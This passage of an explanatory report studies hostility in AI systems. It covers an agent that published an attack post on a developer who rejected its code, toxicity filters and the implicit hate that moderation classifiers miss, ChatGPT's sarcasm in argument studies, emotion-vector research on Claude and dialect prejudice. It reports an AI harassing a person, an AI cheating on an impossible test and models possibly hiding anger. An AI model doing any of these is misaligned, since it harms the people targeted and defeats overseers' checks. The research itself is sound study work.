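One explanation, based on the persona account, is that the file describes a recognisable type of person, a proud and combative programmer who expects to be bullied. Such people do write angry posts when someone rejects their work. A rule against being an asshole does little to change that impression, because a person like that might easily have written it. The operator's everyday messages, which included "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want", also allowed such a post.

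It is less certain that the agent acted alone. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand, and described the project as a "social experiment", yet left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh put the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%, according to Slashdot. Commenters on Hacker News were more suspicious. Some pointed out that the operator had access to the same blog throughout, and others thought the operator had given more direction than the published account describes.

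Shambaugh argued in a follow-up post that human involvement would change little, because the agent didn't refuse to write the attack, as ChatGPT or Claude would have on their own websites. One reader replied that a user could instead ask for an emotional argument against discrimination, which might produce much the same text and give a model less reason to refuse.

Even if the agent did act alone, it's unclear how much the operator's wording contributed. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md already included an instruction to have opinions and described the file as "yours to evolve". Agents can edit the file, so the published text may include lines the agent added. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders can't tell which one wrote the post, or whether another model with the same file would have accepted the rejection politely.

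## Filters that act while the model is writing

An output filter, such as the hate speech check that xAI promised for Grok, can stop abuse from reaching the user when the system prompt fails to prevent it. Some filters block text that scores as abusive, while others change the probabilities from which the software draws each word. The model's own tendencies return as soon as the operator switches the filter off.

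### Scoring a reply and blocking it

The simplest method is to score the finished reply for toxicity and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless replies.

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. As *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out, the user may therefore read a harmful reply before a classifier has judged it. Holding back every reply until the check is complete avoids this but makes users wait.

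Newer filters therefore score the reply as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained on about 29,000 replies with a label on every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. The filter rates each new token using the prompt and the text so far, and stops the reply after k harmful tokens. A larger k means fewer false alarms but later stops. The filter's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives harmful and harmless replies equal weight, was above 0.95 after an average of 18% of the tokens, which is about as good as reading the whole reply.

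This result is less informative about abuse that the prompt didn't invite, because only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in the dataset answered a harmless prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that a filter can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. That shortcut would give the right answer about 79% of the time on this dataset, and the filter did better.

Stopping too early can cut off a legitimate answer, such as an explanation of why a word is offensive. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks the reply after each sentence. On unsafe replies, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the test. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a filter to forecast whether the likely continuations will be harmful, so it can act before any abuse appears.

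### Changing the probabilities of the next word

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced a filter that runs two extra models beside the main one. The "expert" has had further training on harmless comments and the "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, the probabilities of the next token are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

- z is the list of scores that the main model gives to all possible next tokens.
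- z⁺ and z⁻ are the corresponding scores from the expert and the anti-expert.
- α sets the strength of the filter.
- softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Adding scores before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the three models' probabilities for a token, its new probability is proportional to P × (P⁺/P⁻)^α.

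Suppose the text so far is "You deleted the file again, you" and only two words can follow. The main model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "genius" 0.4. The expert gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the anti-expert 0.8 and 0.2. With α at 1, "idiot" gets 0.6 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.15 and "genius" gets 0.4 × (0.8/0.2) = 1.6. Dividing each by their total gives 9% and 91%. With α at 2, "idiot" falls to 0.6%. But "genius" is sarcastic here, so the likely sentence is still contemptuous even though the filter has made the open insult unlikely.

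Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large over 25 continuations from 0.520 to 0.128, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. The expert alone reduced the toxicity probability only to 0.464, so most of the reduction came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Even an anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity substantially.

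Human raters saw a smaller benefit. In paired comparisons, they judged DExperts' continuation less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged GPT-2's less toxic. The gap was small partly because most of GPT-2's individual continuations were already harmless.

### Repeating the experiment in 2026

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with GPT-2 Small and one continuation per prompt. Perspective API scored 4.2% of the unfiltered continuations at 0.5 or higher, and none of the filtered ones. On prompts from ToxiGen, whose toxic statements mostly avoid slurs and swearing, 1.5% of the filtered continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

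A rate of zero would probably not hold in a larger test. If continuations are independent, Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.128 over 25 attempts means about 0.5% of filtered continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues also added a repetition penalty only to the filtered runs, which could have affected the comparison.

The 1.5% is harder to interpret, because Surana and colleagues didn't run the unfiltered model on ToxiGen. Perspective API also misses much implicit hate, so the true rate could be higher. They attribute the 1.5% to the anti-expert, which was trained mainly on openly toxic comments. This is plausible, because the filter doesn't discourage a word when the expert and anti-expert give it equal probability (a ratio of 1).

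DExperts also increased the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, and to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen. ToxiGen may have taken longer because its continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would raise 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. This explanation is simpler than the one Surana and colleagues suggest, that the method requires more computation on difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues had measured a slowdown of only two to three times, about what running three models should cause, so much of the tenfold slowdown may come from how Surana and colleagues ran the software.

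### Adjusting the prompt until the reply passes

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, developed a filter called TIDE that needs only a toxicity classifier and access to the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. TIDE changes the embeddings of the prompt as follows:

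1. The model writes a reply and the classifier scores it. If the score is below 0.5, the software keeps the reply.
2. Otherwise, the software makes several copies of the embeddings with small random changes, and the model writes a reply to each.
3. From the scores of these replies, the software estimates which direction of change increases toxicity fastest.
4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction and starts again, up to ten times.

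The estimate in the third step is

g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ.

X stands for the prompt's embeddings, Φ for the toxicity score of the resulting reply, Uᵢ for one of N random changes, and μ for their size. Each random change shifts g towards itself if it raises the score and away from itself if it lowers the score. The final changes were so small that converting the embeddings back into words always gave the original prompt.

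Saglam and Kalogerias tested several filters on GPT-2 Large, using three replies to each of 1,199 prompts that tend to produce abuse. DeStein, one of the methods in the table, steers the model's internal activity.

| Filter | Prompts with a toxic reply | Average of the highest scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| DeStein | 6.2% | 0.116 | 8.72 |
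| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps adjusting the prompt until Perspective API scores the reply below 0.5, and the test used the same classifier and threshold. DeStein did better on the average of the highest scores, though its text was less fluent. TIDE still did well when a different classifier, Detoxify, scored the replies, but Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective API, so the two classifiers probably miss some of the same hostility. TIDE also took up to about nine seconds per prompt.

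DExperts did far worse here than in the other two experiments. The prompts were harder, and Saglam and Kalogerias used a low-randomness setting, which makes a model nearly always pick its most likely token. DExperts chooses only among tokens to which the main model already gives a high probability, so this setting probably left it few alternatives.

### Why classifiers miss implicit hostility

All these filters depend on a classifier or on labelled examples of abuse, and both work best on overt hostility. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found that language models can write implicitly toxic text that widely used classifiers fail to flag.

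*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) traces part of the problem to the classifiers' training data. Researchers often collect abusive comments by searching for keywords, so hostile comments without swear words are rare in their collections. In one collection, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data can rely on swear words and group names.

Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen so that neither shortcut would work. It contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 groups. The statements are split almost equally between toxic and harmless, and 98.2% of them contain no profanity or slurs. One toxic statement describes a group as good at sports and entertainment, "but not much else".

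Further training on ToxiGen helps a classifier detect toxic text, but mostly text similar to ToxiGen's. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured how often the classifier HateBERT ranked a toxic statement above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Training raised this rate from 57% to 96% on ToxiGen, but only from 60% to 67% on the human-written posts in *Latent Hatred*.

Another difficulty is that the text may not state the hostile claim. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) gives the example of a post that says groups that increase crime harm the community, and that a certain group increases crime in the town. Readers can infer that the group harms the community and should be expelled.

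Su and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, disguised versions of such arguments, and it recognised 23.0% as hateful. The figure rose to 92.4% when the researchers added the unstated premise, which made the task much easier by stating the accusation openly. The model therefore often failed to infer hostility that it could recognise when it was spelled out.

### What current moderation classifiers catch

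Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table shows the share of hateful texts each service missed. The hate in the last two collections is mostly implicit, and the texts in the last one were written by people.

| Service | Explicit comments | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 25.1% |
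| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 75.4% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's service missed the fewest explicitly hateful comments, but it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The miss rate of 33.2% given for OpenAI's service is inconsistent with the 70.3% accuracy reported for the same test, which implies that it missed about 54%.

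Some of these misses come from the choice of threshold. Perspective API scored a hateful ToxiGen statement higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. But at the threshold used, it missed three-quarters of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones.

More recent classifiers have the same weakness. Su and colleagues tested 12 of them on 4,745 hateful posts and three rewrites of each. The first rewrite turns the post into an argument, the second also refers to the targeted group indirectly, and the third is a social media post that hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows how much each classifier caught.

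| Classifier | Original post | Argument | Indirect reference | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

GPT5-mini is a general-purpose model, and the other three named classifiers are small models built for moderation. The low figures for insinuation are partly due to the test. Human annotators found the intended hostility in only 64% of a sample of those posts, so even a careful reader would not flag them all. Su and colleagues also didn't test harmless posts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

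*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that several cooperating AI agents caught 75% of implicitly hateful posts on average, compared with 42% to 59% for methods that simply prompt a model. Many of the remaining errors involved stereotypes that require social or political knowledge to recognise.

Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and offers no help with moving to another service. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues find problems with the main replacements too. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a written policy, so their results depend on its wording.

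### How a filter changes the mix of hostility

Suppose a model writes 1,000 hostile replies, 800 overtly hostile and 200 implicitly. A filter that catches 95% of the overt replies and 40% of the implicit ones leaves 40 overt and 120 implicit. The number of hostile replies falls by 84%, to 160, but the implicit share rises from 20% to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed.

This shift depends on the ratio between the two miss rates. Here they are 60% and 5%, so an implicit reply is 12 times as likely to get through, and the ratio of implicit to explicit replies rises from 1 to 4 to 3 to 1. With Amazon's miss rates for ToxiGen and explicit comments, the implicit share would be 62%. With the three moderation models' average miss rates for insinuation and original posts in *SoftHateBench*, it would be 41%, because those models also miss more of the original posts.

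An operator who checked the remaining replies with the same classifier and threshold would find no hostility, because the filter has already blocked every reply the classifier would flag. Finding the other 160 hostile replies requires human readers or a classifier with different weaknesses.

A filter that changes words instead of blocking replies could also create implicit hostility, as in the "idiot" and "genius" example. If a tenth of the 760 overt replies that the filter caught became sarcastic, there would be 196 implicit replies, almost as many as before filtering. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Surana and colleagues measured how often this happens.

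## Hostility without insults in long arguments

People use both insults and sarcasm when they argue, so arguments should show whether training and filters suppress insults more than sarcasm. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), the linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University compared ChatGPT's replies in real arguments with what the people involved had said. ChatGPT used far fewer swear words, but about three times as many of its turns contained sarcasm or other implied rudeness. Its replies also became ruder as the arguments went on, and a few contained threats.

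### Answering rudeness with rudeness

People tend to answer courtesy with courtesy and insults with insults. In 2021, Culpeper and Tantucci named this the Principle of (Im)politeness Reciprocity, which they define as a pressure to match the politeness or rudeness that a speaker perceives or expects from others. They compare it to keeping accounts, where a polite request creates a credit that the listener repays by complying politely, and an insult creates a debt that a similar insult settles.

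The principle describes a tendency, and people often depart from it. Someone who stays calm after an insult may be taking the moral high ground, which makes an impression on bystanders because they expected an insult in return.

A base model would learn the same tendency from next-token prediction, because one insult makes another more likely in transcripts of arguments.

### Rudeness by implication

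Most rudeness in arguments is conventional, meaning that it uses words or stock phrases that people already recognise as rude. In an earlier study of face-to-face disputes involving religious hate crime, Culpeper and colleagues classed 89.3% of the impolite utterances this way. Implicational impoliteness is rudeness that a listener has to work out from the words and their context together. It covers much the same ground as implicit hostility, and Culpeper identified three things that trigger it:

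- A statement that breaks the normal rules for exchanging information. On a television talent show, Simon Cowell told a contestant that they were the worst singer in the world. He can't have heard every singer, so listeners understand him to mean that the contestant is very bad.
- Polite words that clash with the rest of the sentence or with the situation. An example of the first is "thank you … for ruining my day". An example of the second is warmly thanking someone who has just damaged your car.
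- Ordinary words that don't suit the situation, such as a child telling a parent to be quiet. Leaving out expected politeness, such as thanks for a gift, has the same effect.

Implied rudeness isn't necessarily milder. In a small study by Culpeper, people tended to rate unconventional rudeness as more impolite than the conventional kind, other things being equal.

### Five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper used transcripts of five arguments over parking spaces, which participants had filmed and posted on YouTube. They gave ChatGPT the background to each dispute. At each turn, they showed it everything said so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. ChatGPT therefore wrote an alternative to each line a real person had spoken. After each reply, the researchers asked it to explain its choice.

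They coded the human and ChatGPT turns by the same rules and gave each turn a score:

impoliteness = 2 × (rude formulas) + (rude or negative words) + (1 if the turn targets "you") + (length, rescaled).

In one dispute, a bystander told a driver that her mouth was disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed. The two formulas add 4 points, the two negative words add 2, and the word "you" adds 1. The turn's length of 24 words adds about 2.6, for a total of about 9.5.

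The score has two weaknesses. First, it depends heavily on length. On the scale used for that dispute, a civil 24-word reply would get 2.6 points, while a bare "Idiot!" would get only about 1.7, because it gets 3 points for rudeness but loses about 1.3 for being a single word. Second, like the toxicity classifiers, the score mostly measures overt hostility. The researchers recorded implied rudeness separately and gave it no points, so a sarcastic turn with no rude word or formula gets points only for its length and for "you".

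Tantucci and Culpeper drew each dispute as a network, using circles sized by score for the turns and arrows to show who answered whom. They then estimated the differences with Bayesian regression, which gives a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Measure | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Rude or negative words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
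| Turns with implied rudeness | 27% | 9% |

Per 100 turns, ChatGPT used about 12 rude words, compared with 38 for the people. It was rude by implication in 27 turns, compared with 9 for the people. This difference in implied rudeness is the clearest result in the study. ChatGPT's odds of using it were about 3.5 times the people's, with a range of roughly 2 to 6.

The difference in the overall score, 0.53 points, is less certain. The paper's text gives a range of 0.04 to 0.73, but that range belongs to another row of the appendix table. The correct range is 0.08 to 0.97.

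In one exchange, a driver asked another man whether he was swearing at him and threatened to smash the man's glasses into his face. The man answered with two obscenities, whereas ChatGPT's version of his reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

ChatGPT's replies were occasionally ruder than the human replies they replaced. When a second driver joined the same argument, she said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move. ChatGPT had her say "Jesus, get a grip" and tell him that a parking space was "not a war zone".

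### Whether ChatGPT matched and escalated

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that both ChatGPT and the people normally matched the rudeness of the turn they were answering. Tantucci and Culpeper seem to measure reciprocity as the difference between a reply's score and the previous turn's. This difference averaged −0.05 for ChatGPT and was 0.10 higher for the people, with a range of −0.44 to 0.65 for the gap between the two.

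An average difference near zero between the rudeness scores of turns and their replies is weak evidence that the replies match the turns. Suppose four turns score 1, 5, 1 and 5, and their replies score 5, 1, 5 and 1. The average difference is zero, although every reply is four points away from its turn. A better test would check whether the rudest turns received the rudest replies.

The evidence for escalation is also thin. ChatGPT's score rose by an estimated 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every 12 or 13 turns. A single swear word adds one point, and so do about six extra words of any kind. The paper's main text gives the range for the per-turn rise as 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because the estimate of 0.08 falls outside it. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the true rise could be close to zero.

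Some replies were much worse than this average. In one dispute, ChatGPT had one speaker call another a "speccy little gobshite" and the other threaten to key his car.

The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Tantucci and Culpeper attribute it to ChatGPT's growing exposure to hostility over the conversation. But real disputes tend to escalate, so the later turns were probably ruder, and the regression doesn't control for their rudeness. Placing the same hostile remark early in one transcript and late in another would show whether the length of the argument matters by itself.

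The study also suggests that ChatGPT used sarcasm to avoid a more violent confrontation. In both datasets, implied rudeness was associated with lower reciprocity scores. However, nobody in the videos heard ChatGPT's lines, so the study can't show that its sarcasm would have calmed anyone. The scoring could also explain part of the pattern, since it is designed to give a low score to a reply that is contemptuous but sarcastic.

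### Training for restraint and imitation of people

Tantucci and Culpeper call their explanation the "AI moral dilemma". Post-training and moderation push ChatGPT towards politeness, but the model also learned to imitate human conversation, in which people respond to rudeness with rudeness. They propose that in a long argument, the hostile text in the conversation can outweigh the model's general training. They consider this conflict inescapable for any machine built to imitate people.

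The first part is plausible and fits what happened with system prompts, where context changed which kind of speaker a model imitated. The claim that the conflict is inescapable is much weaker. Staying calm under abuse is also normal human behaviour, so under the same principle a developer can train an assistant to imitate people who stay calm. In published guidelines that the paper quotes, OpenAI asks ChatGPT to show warmth and gentleness.

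Lancaster University's announcement, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, went further than the paper. It begins with the claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". But an argument, like a system prompt, affects ChatGPT only while the text remains in its input. The experiment also gave ChatGPT no reason for revenge, because none of the abuse was aimed at it.

Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports OpenAI's response that the researchers had tested GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The company also said it had since updated its default systems and made its model more reliable in long conversations. This limits what we can conclude from the study about ChatGPT today, but we can still ask why GPT-4o wrote those replies.

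### An inclination or a role

The replies have at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have kept a hostile inclination from its original training, which the long arguments brought out. Or it may have been good at predicting what an angry driver would say. Under the second explanation, a model with no hostile inclination should still write insults, and more of them as the drivers get angrier.

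The request for a "plausible response" by a named speaker favours the second explanation, because a plausible response from an angry driver is an angry one. This holds even though Tantucci and Culpeper stress that they asked ChatGPT to respond to each turn and not to reproduce the human conversation.

In its explanations, ChatGPT also wrote like an outside analyst, calling its own line "the projected reply" and referring to the speakers by letter. This suggests that GPT-4o was treating the task as analysis, though the explanations are weak evidence because models can misdescribe themselves. It sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for an academic project. Their confirmation would have made insults more acceptable than in an ordinary conversation.

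Two linguists who were not involved in the study made similar objections in Hill (2026), *‘I’ll key your car’*. Marta Andersson of Uppsala University praised the study for showing that ChatGPT can retaliate over a series of prompts without any trick designed to break its safeguards. But she said it doesn't show that the model will become rude "simply because a user is being aggressive". Dan McIntyre doubted that ChatGPT would produce such language outside the study's tightly defined situations.

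Role-play doesn't fully explain the hostility. A perfect imitation would have matched the real drivers in both rude words and sarcasm. GPT-4o used a third as many rude words as the drivers and three times as much implied rudeness, so something else had changed the form of the hostility.

Post-training may explain why GPT-4o is hostile without using insults in long arguments, because it could have suppressed swearing while leaving contempt in place. GPT-4o may also have learned much of its dialogue from novels and scripts, whose characters are wittier than people in real arguments. Culpeper and colleagues have argued that people in heated disputes rely on ready-made insults because sarcasm takes more thought. A model answering one prompt at a time isn't under the same pressure to reply quickly.

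Running the same transcripts through the base version of a model would help to separate these explanations. If the base model swore as much as the drivers and was rarely sarcastic, post-training would be the likely cause of the shift. The training text would be the more likely cause if the base model was as sarcastic as the post-trained one. To test for a hostile inclination, researchers would also need a condition in which the abuse is aimed at the assistant and the assistant answers as itself. They would need more material too, since there are only five disputes and all are about parking.

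### When users are rude to the assistant

Tantucci and Culpeper cite an experiment closer to that condition, in which Quan and Chen (2025) gave ChatGPT 4.0 deliberately impolite prompts. Its replies were less engaged than its replies to polite prompts, but not clearly rude. This is compatible with the Lancaster study's result because the tasks differed. Quan and Chen had ChatGPT answer artificial prompts as the assistant, while the Lancaster study had it write lines for angry strangers in real arguments.

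A less engaged reply could still be a mild form of the third trigger, in which a speaker leaves out politeness that the listener expects, or it could just be an attempt to be brief with an irritated user. Both would be classed as harmless in a count of insults, and any difference is visible only by comparing them with replies to polite users.

Evidence about newer versions of ChatGPT is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a recent version swearing at the writer without warning. The article links this to OpenAI's updates, which were meant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context, but the writer didn't know whether OpenAI had intended the swearing. Adapting tone to context carries some risk, since an instruction to match a thread's tone helped to make Grok abusive, but one columnist's experience can't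 show how often ChatGPT's tone goes wrong.

### Representations of anger in Claude

Rating a model's replies can't show what is happening inside the model when it replies calmly. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on the model's internal representations of emotions, and they don't claim that Claude feels anything.

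They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character who felt the emotion but never named it. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and calculated a direction for each emotion:

v(anger) = average activity in angry stories − average activity across all emotions.

The researchers then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral dialogues. The resulting "angry" vector made swearing and words such as "rage" and "fury" more likely.

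Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering these vectors changed Claude's replies to users with implausible beliefs, including one who thought their paintings predicted disasters. Strengthening the vectors for anger, fear or desperation made the replies harsher, as did weakening those for happiness, love or calm. Strengthening the happiness, love or calm vectors made Claude more likely to agree with the user. Without steering, Claude politely told the painter that the apparent predictions were probably coincidence. With the "calm" vector strongly suppressed, it swore and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist immediately.

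In another test, stronger steering made the hostility more overt. The researchers asked Claude to describe what it is like to explain science in simple terms, and steered it towards "hostile" as it processed the task description. At a strength of 0.1, the answer was normal. At 0.3, Claude accused people who simplify science of "exposing your own ignorance and insecurity". At 0.5, it called the user a "pathetic little worm". These are single examples, but they suggest that a moderate level of the "hostile" representation can produce contempt without slurs or swearing.

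The "angry" vector did not always indicate hostility towards the user. For instance, it was active when Claude reasoned about a request to increase gambling among low-income young people, and when Claude refused to help make a product addictive for children. Removing the vector completely might therefore make a model worse at recognising that something is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this risk about suppressing negative emotions in general.

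### How Claude represents an angry user

Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. From these they calculated separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. The direction for an angry other party was most similar to the speaker's directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. When the researchers steered Claude towards it after a greeting, Claude apologised.

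Across all the emotions, a more agitated state in one party tended to go with a calmer one in the other (a correlation of −0.47), which is the opposite of repaying rudeness with rudeness. One exception could matter for subtle hostility, because the direction for a nervous other party was closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Claude was reassuring when steered in this direction, so the similarity doesn't mean it is curt with nervous users. Claude also wrote the dialogues, so they may reflect its ideas about how an assistant should respond.

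Much of this machinery comes from the original training text. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activity of the emotion vectors just before each reply, in both the base model and the finished assistant. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and "spiteful", "obstinate" and "enthusiastic" less active. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds "exasperated" to the emotions that became less active.

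The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model. If it does, post-training changed the wording of the replies and also made a representation linked to spite less active. Preference training likewise made GPT-2's toxic neurons less active.

### Calm replies and deflected anger

A calm reply to an angry user could conceal an angry state in the model. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. For example, a man passed over for promotion tells a colleague that it's fine. The dialogues covered all 210 combinations of 15 emotions, with 100 examples of each combination.

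The directions the researchers found differed from the ordinary emotion vectors. The direction for hidden anger had little similarity to the "angry" vector and was most active on phrases such as "I am not angry" in situations where anger would be natural. When the researchers steered a character towards such a direction, the character usually denied the emotion or became evasive. The researchers concluded that these directions represent the deflection of an emotion, not the emotion itself.

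When Claude received messages from users who were dissatisfied with it, it replied very calmly, and the anger-deflection vector was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, Claude expressed negative emotion openly and the deflection vector stayed inactive.

This is evidence against the idea that Claude is secretly angry at rude users, since concealed anger should activate the ordinary vector too. Claude seems instead to represent a situation in which a person might be angry but doesn't show it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the deflection vectors were also active on some very positive prompts, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

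Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that persists through a conversation, whether or not the character expresses it. They trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activity. It was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The vectors that generalised tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words and applied equally to Claude, the user and fictional characters. A persistent state could still exist in a form that these methods don't detect.

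It is still unknown whether training a model not to express anger removes the underlying representation or teaches the model to hide it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such training may teach concealment, which could spread to other kinds of dishonesty, but they didn't test this by training a model that way.

Their closest evidence is about desperation. In one programming task with a test that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated 30% of the time. When steered moderately towards "desperate", it cheated every time, and its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. An emotion vector can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone. But the researchers produced this effect by steering, and training might not produce it.

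To test directly whether penalising angry wording removes hostility or only hides it, researchers could apply the penalty to one of two copies of a model, then provoke both and compare the activity of the anger and deflection vectors. They would also need to check for sarcasm, unhelpfulness and other behaviour that the penalty would miss. If the penalised copy was polite but still had an active anger vector, or became more sarcastic, the training would have only hidden the hostility.

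Anthropic also suggests changing the original training text to include more examples of people who stay calm under pressure. A similar approach worked with text about well-behaved AI systems, but neither Anthropic paper tests it on anger.

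## Prejudice that remains when slurs are gone

Penalising angry wording can only reduce hostility that is expressed openly. A model can still treat a group worse in polite sentences, for instance by suggesting a lower-status job to one applicant than to an equally qualified applicant from another group. A toxicity classifier would flag neither reply. Researchers have found such unequal treatment in models that no longer insulted people, but they disagree about how to measure it and what it means.

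### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. The study used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Its material included 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

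The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for models as follows:

1. They put a tweet t into a prompt v, such as "a person who says t tends to be".
2. They recorded P(x | v(t)), the probability that the model gives to a word x, such as "lazy", as the continuation.
3. They did the same with tweets in the other dialect and with several wordings of the prompt, then compared the probabilities.

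If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version, the model associates laziness with the dialect. The prompts never mention race. The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The two sets gave broadly consistent results, and the main results combine them.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had had preference training with human feedback. The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists each model's top five adjectives. The table compares these with the answers the models gave when the prompt named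 African Americans openly.

| Model | Group named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

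Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. This comparison is not quite fair, because the people in the surveys judged a named group, while the models judged tweets. When the prompt named the group, four of the five models were more favourable towards it than people had been in any of the surveys. A fairer test would have people rate the same tweets.

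Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard dialects or misspelled text could not adequately explain the stereotypes in models' responses to African American English. They tested these explanations with Appalachian English and with text containing errors. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to bring out the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had a stronger effect.

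### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to test decisions by having the models match tweets to 84 occupations. The models were less likely to associate writers of African American English with any job. The jobs with the weakest links to the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

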